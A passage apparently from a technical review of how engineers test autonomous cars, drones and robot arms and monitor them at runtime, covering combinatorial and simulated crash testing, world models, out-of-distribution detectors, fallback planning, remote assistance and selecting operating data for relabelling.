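The standard's diagram shows how many scenarios each of the four areas contains, which is a poor guide to risk because a small number of unknown hazardous scenarios could still cause most of the harm. The standard also requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release, because new hazards may be discovered and traffic rules may change. Developers argue for coverage statistically and keep checking it, so the standard does not depend on a complete list of scenarios.

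Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to choose scenarios. Twenty conditions with five values each give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. If most failures depend on one condition or on two together, it is enough to test every pair of values from different conditions. There are only 4,750 such pairs (190 pairs of conditions times 25 pairs of values), and each test includes 190 of them, so a few dozen tests can cover them all.

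Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of values for any two of the 20 conditions. For conditions with five values, there is a standard table of 25 tests and six columns in which any two columns show all 25 pairs of values. Each of the 20 conditions gets its own cell in a six-by-six grid. In the first 25 tests, each condition takes its values from the table column with the same number as its grid row. In the other 25, it uses the table column with the same number as its grid column. Any two conditions are in different rows or different columns of the grid, so they use different table columns in at least one half of the tests, and all their pairs of values appear there.

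Such a set misses most failures that need a combination of three or more values. The 50 tests contain at most 40% of the 142,500 possible triples of values, and at most 8% of the combinations of four. If the car fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a pedestrian carries an umbrella, the tests will probably miss the failure. They also miss any condition or value that nobody listed. A neural network can also pass on one image of a combination and fail on another. Wiesbrock adds that a combinatorial set ignores how often conditions occur, so a system's pass rate does not estimate its reliability in use.

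According to Koopman and Wagner, fixed tests also struggle to measure how a driver handles unfamiliar situations. Driving tests for people don't measure this either. Licensing authorities rely on a minimum age, supervised instruction and long experience of how people mature, and they have no equivalent for a machine.

### Searching a simulator for crashes

A simulator allows many more tests, but in ordinary random simulation most of them cover uneventful driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability p of a dangerous event, defined by a short time to collision. Random simulation needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs to estimate p with relative error ε. If p is one in 100,000 and the acceptable error is 10%, that is 10 million runs.

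Their method is a form of importance sampling. It starts with a distribution p₀ of ordinary traffic, simulates a batch of scenes, and picks out the most dangerous few percent. It then shifts the sampling distribution towards those scenes and repeats. The final estimate corrects for the shift by giving a dangerous scene X_i less weight the more the new distribution p_θ over-represents it:

estimate of p = (1/N) × the sum of p₀(X_i)/p_θ(X_i) over the dangerous scenes among N runs

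O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a stretch of California highway. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. It learned to box in the car under test and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. The probability estimate is meaningful only if p₀ resembles real traffic, but the search can still find useful failures if p₀ is somewhat wrong.

By 2026 researchers had applied this kind of search to commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. In 2,000 ordinary simulations with random errors in the other vehicle's perceived position, the truck never crashed. (That is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.15%.)

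Two guided searches followed. Adaptive stress testing trains an attacker by trial and error to choose position errors that cause a crash, preferring likely ones. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs, but most of these crashes followed a similar pattern. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on them and repeats. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved much more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and the other five were failures of the planner.

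The searches choose errors to cause crashes, so these percentages don't measure how often the truck would crash on the road. Warner and colleagues also specified the errors themselves, for example setting the standard deviation of the error in perceived distance to 2 metres at 50 metres. A search over position errors can reveal that the planner relies too heavily on its sensors, but it cannot produce a kind of vehicle that the sensors fail to recognise.

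Realistic crashes are hard to simulate because there are few real ones to copy, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong. The paper scales the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crash types match crash statistics, assuming that crashes rise in proportion to errors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that simulated crashes often leave out the driver's last-second braking or swerving and are too aggressive. A car tuned against implausibly reckless drivers may learn behavior that doesn't suit real traffic. The paper uses records of real crashes to guide the simulation.

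### Generated worlds

In the simulations described so far, engineers had to choose what could vary. A world model can generate scenes that no engineer built. It is a neural network that predicts what the sensors would record next, given the machine's actions. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera images and lidar (laser range) readings. Engineers can change the car's actions, move other road users or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street, which a fleet could not record in quantity. The announcement includes no measurements of how well a car's behaviour in these scenes predicts its behaviour on the road.

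Other developers use generated video for both testing and training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) generates video from seven camera views for up to 45 seconds, and Xiaomi's driving software can drive inside it. *M4World* (2026) was trained on ordinary driving and then on a few clips of a truck hauling trees, and it can generate new scenes with such a truck. Adding those scenes to a detector's training data helped it find more of the trucks without making it worse on ordinary scenes.

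Simulated video can look good and still be a poor test of driving software. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two driving world models and found that the one with better images followed the car's actions less faithfully. They trace the problem to the training data, which mostly show what happens after the actions human drivers chose. If the software under test makes a manoeuvre that people rarely make, the world model has to extrapolate. Developers also cannot directly measure the error in an invented scene, because they have no recording to compare it with. Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers state the range of conditions and the length of simulation for which they have checked a model, and reject results from outside those limits.

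Robot arms are easier to test in both real and generated worlds. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team edited images of a robot's table to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds and used a video model to simulate the robot's attempts. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the team's best policy, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across the types of change. This is encouraging, but the correlation comes from only a handful of conditions, and the predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones.

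A harder test is whether the generated world reveals where a policy begins to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped, for instance because a basket had moved. In one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. The correct answers came from a conventional simulator, not a real robot. A world model can therefore be good at ranking policies but bad at finding the conditions under which each begins to fail, which a developer needs to know before release.

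The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside such a world can also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes, such as physically impossible contacts. The policy's scores would then improve in simulation, but it would perform no better in reality.

### Training a controller to cope with change

Engineers can also prepare a machine for conditions they cannot specify exactly. In domain randomisation, they give each simulated training run its own random mass, friction, motor strength and so on, and train one policy to do well across all of them. If θ stands for these physical properties and J(π, θ) for the performance of policy π under them, the aim is

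choose π to maximise the average of J(π, θ) over randomly sampled θ

The method assumes that reality resembles one of the sampled variations. It also forces a compromise. A drone that must carry anything from a letter to a 2-kilogram parcel may fly too cautiously with both. A policy trained to adapt can do better by inferring the weight from how the drone responds and adjusting its behaviour.

In *OCCAM*, Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor (2024) built a system of this kind for tuning a robot's controller. They simulated many robots with different physical properties and recorded how well various controller settings worked on each. They then trained a network on these data to predict performance as Φw, where Φ is a set of patterns that the network computes from recent sensor readings, the task and the proposed settings, and w is a short list of weights. They trained the network for adaptation by updating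 w on a few measurements from one simulated robot, checking the resulting predictions, and adjusting the network so that the next update would work better.

In use, the network stays fixed and only w changes. After each trial, the system compares the measured performance y with its prediction:

w_new = w_old + K(y − Φw_old)

The factor K depends on the uncertainty in the weights and the noise in the measurements. The system then searches for the settings with the best predicted performance, taking uncertainty into account. Adaptive control makes similar corrections during operation, but here the designers fix the adaptation method and its available patterns before release.

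Sanghvi and colleagues tested the system on a simulated race car, quadrotor and four-legged robot, each with 15 sets of physical properties outside the training range. It earned a higher average reward than expert-tuned settings and the rival methods on all three, usually after 10 to 20 seconds of data. Versions that did not update the weights, or that skipped the rehearsal, did worse.

This is good evidence that preparation can help in cases that weren't simulated. However, the test robots had unfamiliar values of familiar properties, such as mass and friction. The system also needs a measurable score and enough time to try different settings. A drone with an unexpectedly heavy parcel can spend ten seconds trying them, but a drone heading for a crane can't.

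### General knowledge from pretraining

A policy built on a large pretrained model may cope with an object its designers never considered, because the model's training images or text included something like it. This assumes that the knowledge carries over to choosing actions. The Gemini Robotics team tested this using policies that combined a vision-language model with a year of recordings of people operating robots remotely. They introduced coloured cloths as new backgrounds, soft toys as distractions, and unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush and a toy jeep.

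The soft toys hurt the best policy's performance least, a new background hurt it more, and unfamiliar objects hurt it most. All five policies in this part of the study had low success rates with unfamiliar objects. Many of the best policy's failures came from not following the instruction. For example, when told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. General knowledge had evidently made the policy tolerant of irrelevant novelty, but the policy was much less able to act on unfamiliar things that mattered to the task.

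These results are from 2025, and robot policies have improved quickly since then. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found sharp drops in success with newer generalist policies, sometimes after small changes to a scene. They were looking for such drops, so their results show that the drops occur but not how common they are.

### What a simulator cannot represent

Critics of design-time coverage object that a simulator can only test what a person or a generator can represent. World models weaken this objection by drawing on far more video than one company could record. But representing a scene does not ensure that a car handles it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column in the Chinese trade publication DoNews, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June over closed work zones. The column points out that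 both kinds of scene are familiar to the industry.

Adaptive training answers the objection when a change affects the machine in a way similar to those covered in training. If a kite string gets tangled in one of the drone's propellers, the drone may compensate, because the effect resembles that of a weak motor. But the training would not help it infer that a child is holding the other end of the string.

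A pretrained model might make that connection, because people have filmed and described many kites. It therefore answers more of the objection than randomised physics does, but its designers cannot predict which connections it will make. The Gemini team learned that its robot preferred the banana only because the team thought of a brush and tested it. A generator trained on similar video may share the policy's blind spots, in which case the policy would pass the simulated test in scenes where both are wrong.

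## Recognising a new situation and staying safe in it

For engineers to improve a control system without waiting for an accident, the system must both stay safe in new situations and detect that they are new. If a delivery drone hits a draped crane, its engineers learn something, but the crash may destroy the drone and injure or kill a bystander. Nobody gets hurt if the drone happens to miss the crane by a metre, but unless it detects that the scene is unusual, it soon overwrites the images and the engineers learn nothing.

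Sinha and colleagues, who devised the delivery-drone example, consider runtime monitoring essential because engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a longer-term use for the same monitors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A developer's safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and a monitor can log evidence that one of these assumptions no longer holds.

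### Distance from the training data

The most direct kind of monitor measures how far a sensor reading is from the training data and outputs an anomaly score. A score above some threshold triggers an alarm. This monitor may flag a new kind of kite, but it probably won't flag the plain grey wall that the drone's detector misreads, because the training set is full of grey walls. Dario and colleagues built a simple version for their runway detector. It computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.

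They combined it with two other monitors. One checks the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach, which is part of the operational design domain (ODD). The other checks the values in the detector's last layer and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) |
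|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Detector's internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but only about a quarter of their rejections were justified. Dario and colleagues think this loses too many images for a safety-critical system.

The image-property monitor did better on artificially corrupted images. With the mildest level of added noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. With a moderate "frosted" blur, it missed about 85% of the errors. A draped crane on a sunny day could also have ordinary brightness and edges, so the monitor might not flag it.

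Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor very good at separating new images from old ones can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by this ability does not identify the one that catches the most errors.

### Predictive uncertainty

Other monitors use the model's own predictions to estimate functional uncertainty, the doubt about individual predictions. The simplest uses the confidence score that a classifier attaches to its answer. Ensemble methods train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. Another method needs less computation because it reruns a single network with random parts switched off. However, networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer.

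Robot arms have the opposite problem, because a policy can give very different answers that are all correct. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half of its sampled plans go each way, they differ widely even though each one is fine. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy instead of variance. They sample a batch of action sequences for the same observation, sort the actions into bins, and compute how evenly the samples spread:

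entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of samples in bin i. Two equal groups of plans give an entropy of 1 bit, however far apart the groups are. Samples scattered evenly over 16 bins give 4 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

### Disagreement between sensors or modules

A monitor can also compare two estimates of the same quantity and raise a flag if they differ by more than a set amount. It might compare an obstacle's distance as estimated by a camera and by a laser rangefinder, or a detector's outputs on successive images. If a pedestrian vanishes for one frame and then reappears, the detector's output is wrong for at least one of the frames. For a robot arm, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing a learned grasp with one computed by classical methods.

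Estimates never agree exactly, so engineers have to decide how much disagreement is too much. They also need a second source of information, but Dario and colleagues note that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Even separate sensors can fail together, for example in thick fog.

### Prediction of task failure

Since many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, some monitors are designed to predict whether the task will fail. Römer and colleagues combine their entropy score with a novelty score. They train a small network on successful runs to imitate the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and use the imitation error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations, as the novelty score. The monitor adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. This avoids stopping the robot for an odd background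 it can handle, but the monitor will miss a failure in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing.

The thresholds are set using only successful runs, so calibration doesn't require making the robot fail on purpose. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates its monitors similarly, setting each threshold so that 90% of successful calibration runs never cross it. It also warns against judging a monitor by its detection time, because a useless monitor that raises an alarm immediately on every run would have an excellent one.

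A scene can still look fine while the next action is about to ruin it. For example, a gripper may be in the right place just before it knocks over a cup. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore judge the proposed action as well as the current image. They first train a detector on successful and failed runs. Every frame of a successful run has a risk target of 0, while in a failed run of T frames the target rises steadily:

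risk target at frame t = t / (T − 1)

A second network uses the current scene and the proposed actions to predict how the detector would represent the scene afterwards. The detector scores this predicted representation, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high.

In one simulated test, with a policy that succeeded in 53.6% of its runs, Liu and colleagues' monitor raised its first alarm on average 33% of the way through a failed run. The older method of Römer and colleagues averaged 81%, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the very end. But the new monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) was 77%, compared with 81% for the older method. In another test, with a better policy, a plain novelty detector was nearly as quick as the new monitor and slightly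 more accurate.

The method needs recordings of failures, which are easier to collect from a robot arm that drops cups than from a drone that crashes. The labels are also crude, because a run ruined by a slip in the first second gets the same rising targets as one that fails only at the end.

### Faults that leave the inputs looking normal

Most of these monitors look for something unusual in the readings or predictions. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, study faults that give no such sign, because the system's dynamics change while the distribution of its data stays the same. If one of the drone's motors weakens on a gusty day, for example, the drone's speeds, tilts and motor commands may all stay within their usual ranges and occur about as often as before. Only the relation between them changes, because the same command now produces less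 thrust.

Such faults are out-of-distribution under the broader definition, a situation missing from the design data, although Banerjee and Gupta do not call them that because they define the term by a shift in the data. Ordinary detectors are poor at finding these faults. Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks in which the faults appear only in the test data, and the performance of existing detectors for sensor recordings fell sharply.

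They also found that published scores for these detectors often depended on using the correct answers to count missed detections as successes and on tuning the alarm threshold on the test data, neither of which is possible in real use. With both practices, even untrained methods could match the leading detectors.

Banerjee and Gupta instead propose recovering a compact model of the dynamics from the recordings and checking whether the system still conforms to it. Their method outperformed the others on all eight benchmarks and on six real-world datasets. For the drone, such a check would compare the motion a command should have produced with the motion that followed.

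### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that seems accurate on a test set can be unbearable in use, because it runs so often. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary ones. Ten checks a second make 36,000 checks an hour, so that is 36 false alarms an hour. If one check in 100,000 involves something truly new, and the monitor catches 95% of those, then

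share of alarms that are real = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

About one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching every new situation instead of 95% of them would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 checks.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. Errors on successive checks are far from independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause another. Requiring three consecutive alarms would therefore leave more false alarms than the one in about 28,000 hours expected if errors were independent. The two further checks also take 0.2 seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres.

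The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. With 36 false alarms an hour, a delivery drone will complete few deliveries if it lands each time, but it may still work well enough if it only saves a few seconds of video. Engineers could therefore use a low threshold for recording and a higher one for the fallback.

They can also choose the threshold from data. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, first decide how large a perception error the controller can tolerate. They then collect trial runs, note the anomaly score at the moment when the error first exceeds that limit, and calibrate the alarm so that it would have caught nearly all of these faults. If the trials contain n faults and δ is the chosen tolerance, then

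chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1)

A bound below 10% needs at least ten recorded faults, and a bound of one in a million would need about a million. A modest bound may be enough if faults are already rare. The bound holds only if the faults in service resemble those in the trials, and it loosens as the two differ. It can cover rain if some trials were rainy, but it gives no guarantee for the draped crane. Sinha and colleagues also cite a proof that, in several settings, out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned with the standard statistical guarantees.

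The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi and must stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added night, rain and snow. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers made 900 test runs. False alarms stayed near zero even when they limited the chance of a missed fault to 5%. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway, and in over 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have failed.

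### An untrusted performer and a simple checker

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safe to do next. One common design splits the controller into a performer, which can be arbitrarily complex, and a checker, which is simple enough to verify thoroughly. The performer proposes an action, and the checker either allows it or replaces it with a safe one, such as the robot helicopter's hard-coded climb near the ground.

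A checker for the drone could enforce a single rule, that it must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. At speed v and with braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 20 metres away, the checker makes the drone brake, whatever command the performer outputs. Engineers can retrain the performer every month without changing this rule.

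The checker still needs the obstacle's position. Sinha and colleagues point out that existing "safety filters" of this type assume either perfect knowledge of the machine's state or an estimate of known accuracy. If the checker gets its distances from the detector that missed the crane, it will approve a flight into the crane. An independent rangefinder would help, provided it can detect the netting.

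### Keeping a fallback within reach

If a drone's vision fails above a busy road, landing there is a poor fallback. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan for perception failures in advance. They first define a recovery set of states in which the machine can remain safe without vision. For the drone, this might be every landed position off the road.

At each step the drone computes two plans. The normal plan uses vision to pursue the delivery. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when vision fails, such as speed and tilt, and must satisfy three conditions:

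- Every state the drone could reach under the fallback plan is safe, for all winds and perception errors within stated limits.
- The plan ends inside the recovery set after a fixed number of steps.
- Its first action is the same as the first action of the normal plan.

Because the two plans share their first action, the drone can continue with either one after taking it. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan it has already computed. Otherwise, it computes two new plans and repeats the process.

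In a simplified two-dimensional simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it could not land. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach as it approached, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a path from which it could land on the far side. A comparison drone looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

The drone in this simulation had a perfect monitor, while the taxiing aircraft used a calibrated one. The guarantee does not hold if the monitor misses the fault. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a false alarm, so the drone would stay on the ground until someone restarted it.

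### Changing the controller outside its design domain

A fixed fallback may be unnecessarily drastic or unsuited to the new conditions. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SAVE, which adjusts the controller while the system is running. Its example is an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessels.

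Before release, engineers divide the ODD into a grid of situations, such as "no vessels of type A, a few of type B, short time to collision". They use test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.

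In operation, SAVE updates these probabilities from what the ship encounters. If the risk from the current situation exceeds a limit, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It gives every situation a criticality score, which is the amount by which the calculated risk exceeds the limit.
2. It blocks the situation with the worst score, so that the ship can no longer continue through it. In practice, the ship makes an emergency stop there.
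3. It recalculates the risk and repeats, until the requirements hold or it reaches the maximum number of blocked situations.

Vázquez and colleagues tried this on 20 simulated variants with randomly disturbed probabilities. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20. SAVE found a controller that met them in 14, with at most four blocked situations.

The requirements were very loose. One allowed up to a 95% chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations, and the other allowed up to a 99% chance of having too little time to react. The results show that the adaptation works as a procedure, but a ship that met these limits could still be very dangerous. The model also assumes that the emergency stop succeeds, because it treats a blocked situation as one where nothing further can go wrong. SAVE can detect a vessel that behaves unusually only if the behaviour changes the probabilities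 in its grid. It could detect a hazard that the grid doesn't describe, such as a drifting net, only indirectly.

### Asking a person

Driverless-car companies already rely on people for many situations that their software can't handle. Koopman argues that outside tightly restricted conditions, robotaxis aren't currently viable without remote assistants, and that these assistants do safety-critical work even when companies describe it as advice. He gives four conditions for doing this safely:

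1. The car has to know when to ask. Koopman calls this far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the cases where they need help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what led up to it. A person lying on the road may have tripped or may have been hit by the car, and the live video may not show which.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
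4. The company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare, through training and monitoring, because the car can't correct them. If it asks about a traffic light and the assistant wrongly answers "green", it will drive through a red light.

False alarms also increase the number of assistants a fleet needs. If each call takes two minutes, a car that makes 36 unnecessary calls an hour needs 72 minutes of help, more than one assistant can give. If 1,000 cars each call once an hour, about 33 assistants can handle the average load. But if a power cut makes all 1,000 call at once, the last car waits about an hour. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges.

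A machine could reduce the load by learning which requests are necessary. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a "competence-aware system" that does this with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the second, the robot asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can take over, and at the highest, it acts alone. The robot learns from approval, disapproval, overrides and the absence of feedback.

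Basich and colleagues define "competence" more narrowly than usual, as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost in a given state, including the cost to the person. The robot predicts how the person would respond at each level and uses those predictions to choose one.

The prediction may fail because the person pays attention to something the robot's model leaves out. Suppose a delivery robot asks permission to open closed doors and gets approval half the time. The answers look random under the robot's model, but the person may be approving light doors and refusing heavy ones. The method looks for a state in which the robot has had plenty of feedback but still can't predict the person's answers. It then searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with the answers, such as door size, and adds the feature if this improves predictions on feedback held back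 for testing.

The researchers tested this on a simulated campus. At first the robot considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility at crossings, door size, and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling. To make the problem harder, the researchers made 5% of the person's answers random and, in one building, made each door's colour always match its size.

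With random delivery routes, the robot found the features that mattered and eventually chose the best level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. A version that couldn't add features improved by only a few percentage points and needed more feedback. When the robot repeated a single route, it never found the missing features for crossings, because it used only one crossing and the answers there didn't vary enough.

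The robot learned when to ask for help, not how to open heavy doors, which makes the robot and its human helper more competent as a team. The method needs a helper who knows what the robot can do and answers consistently, and the robot's sensors must already record the missing feature. The simulated robot could also act alone wherever there was no obstacle, so on a real campus the method would not make it ask about an obstacle it had failed to recognise.

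## Choosing which operating data to learn from

A delivery drone that takes ten 2-megabyte images a second records 72 gigabytes an hour, most of it ordinary flying. Storage is limited, and people can't label all the data. Sinha and colleagues add that collecting more can bring diminishing returns. Collections of driving data from cars can reach hundreds of millions of hours of clips, according to *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

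Saving images only after a crash would discard nearly all of the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector gets 1% of images wrong and the drone crashes once per 100,000 hours. The detector then makes 36 million errors for every crash, and the engineers see only the few made just before the crash. To learn from the others, they need a way to pick useful images out of uneventful flights without knowing the right answers.

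### Scoring a single image

*Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for a small satellite whose cameras watch a model spacecraft. A neural network estimates the model's pose (its position and orientation) from each image. Images taken in orbit may contain new backgrounds, lens flares and faulty pixels. The satellite has little storage and only short, intermittent contact with the ground, and expert labels are expensive. Engineers also want to test each new version of the network before using it, so they retrain on batches of images instead of continuously.

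The method builds on an uncertainty score called SCOD, from Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. It measures how much the prediction for an image x would change if the network's weights moved in ways that the training data leave open:

Unc(x) ≈ Tr(F Σ)

F, the Fisher information matrix for the image, describes how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the weights. Σ describes how much the weights can still vary given the training data. Tr, the trace, sums the diagonal entries of the product. The score is high when the prediction depends on weights that the training data barely constrain.

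For example, suppose a network has two weights and one output, whose noise has variance 1. Training has determined the first weight precisely (variance 0.01) but the second hardly at all (variance 1). If the prediction for an ordinary image changes by 3 per unit change in the first weight and does not depend on the second, the score is 3² × 0.01 = 0.09. If the prediction for an unusual image changes by 2 per unit change in the second weight and does not depend on the first, the score is 2² × 1 = 4.

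For a network with a million weights, each matrix would have a trillion entries. Sharma and colleagues therefore keep only the combinations of weights that most affect predictions on the training data, which they estimate from a compressed random "sketch" of the full matrix. Dropping the other combinations can only raise the score, so this shortcut errs towards flagging too much.

### Choosing a batch

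Suppose the satellite can send down two of three images. A and B are almost identical and show the Earth in the background, while C has a lens flare. Each image has a vector that gives the effect of two weights on its prediction, and training has left both weights equally free, with variance 1:

A = (3, 0), B = (2.9, 0), C = (0, 2)

The uncertainty scores are 9, 8.41 and 4. Sending the two highest-scoring images means sending A and B, but B adds almost nothing once the engineers have labelled A, and neither image helps with lens flares.

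Banerjee and colleagues' solution, DS-SCOD, adapts a method from Pinsler, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation*. (Active learning means letting an algorithm choose which examples people label.) The aim is to find a few images whose combined effect on the network is close to the effect of labelling all of them. Each image gets a weight c_i, which is zero if the method leaves it out, and the method minimises

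(1 − c)ᵀ K (1 − c)

K_ij is the inner product of the vectors for images i and j, which is large when the two images affect the same weights. The whole expression is the squared distance between the sum of all the vectors and the weighted sum of the chosen ones.

In the example, the three vectors add up to (5.9, 2). A and C can match this sum with zero error, using weights of about 1.97 and 1. A and B can't produce the 2 in the second coordinate whatever their weights, so their error is at least 4. The method therefore picks A and C.

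The method can do this only because it may count A almost twice, so that A also represents B. If it had to count every chosen image exactly once, the error would be the squared length of the omitted image's vector, and the method would leave out C instead. The published formula for K also omits Σ, so this step compares the new images with each other but not with the training data.

Duplicates can increase the number of labels needed. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *BatchBALD* (2019) compared picking the highest-scoring images with scoring each batch as a whole. To reach 90% accuracy, picking the highest-scoring images took 120 labels with the original data and 300 when the data contained four repetitions of each image. Scoring the batch as a whole took 100 in both cases. But *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows that BatchBALD can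 still choose the same point twice where the data are noisy, because it doesn't properly separate noise from lack of knowledge.

### The satellite benchmark

Banerjee and colleagues trained the pose network on 300 simulated images with only empty space in the background. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 images, drawn from three categories: empty space, the Earth and lens flares. The share of faulty pixels rose over time to at most 10%. After each batch, a selection rule flagged images, the benchmark supplied their correct poses, and the network retrained on those images before the next batch.

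The researchers scored each rule on a scale where labelling nothing gives 0% of the possible improvement and labelling everything gives 100%. They tried three rules with budgets from 5% to 75% of each batch:

- Random choice improved the network, simply because it kept retraining on recent images.
- Choosing the images with the highest SCOD scores did better on average for the same budget.
- DS-SCOD did better still, and performed about as well as labelling everything with half the labels. With larger budgets it left some unused, and it never labelled more than about 60% of the images.

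In separate tests with only Earth backgrounds or only lens flares, DS-SCOD again came closest to matching the results of labelling every image. In the test with only empty space, none of the selection rules made much difference because the network had already learned those images.

This is good evidence for choosing diverse batches, but the test was easier than the problem a fleet faces. Labelling half of the 2,000 images still means 1,000 labels, more than three times the original training set. New kinds of image were also common in the test, whereas a drone might meet something useful only once in many thousands of images, and halving the labelling would hardly help at that rate. The labels were always correct and arrived before the next batch. Banerjee and colleagues leave delayed labels and tasks other than pose estimation to future work.

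### Rare objects and automatic labels

A model may be uncertain about an example because its training data has too few similar ones or because the image doesn't contain the answer. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of example rare and the second hard. More data may help the model detect a rare example, such as a truck with an odd shape, but it won't reveal more of a hard one, such as a car almost hidden behind another.

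Researchers at Waymo looked for rare vehicles in driving data. They ranked tracks, each of which follows one object through successive frames, and used large vehicles as a stand-in for rare ones. In a random selection, 2.6% of the tracks were large vehicles. Choosing the tracks on which five detectors disagreed most raised this to 13.7%. Ignoring distant objects and those with few laser readings, which are mostly hard to detect rather than rare, raised it to 24.6%. Using a model to estimate how common the features a detector computed for each object were raised it to 30.6%.

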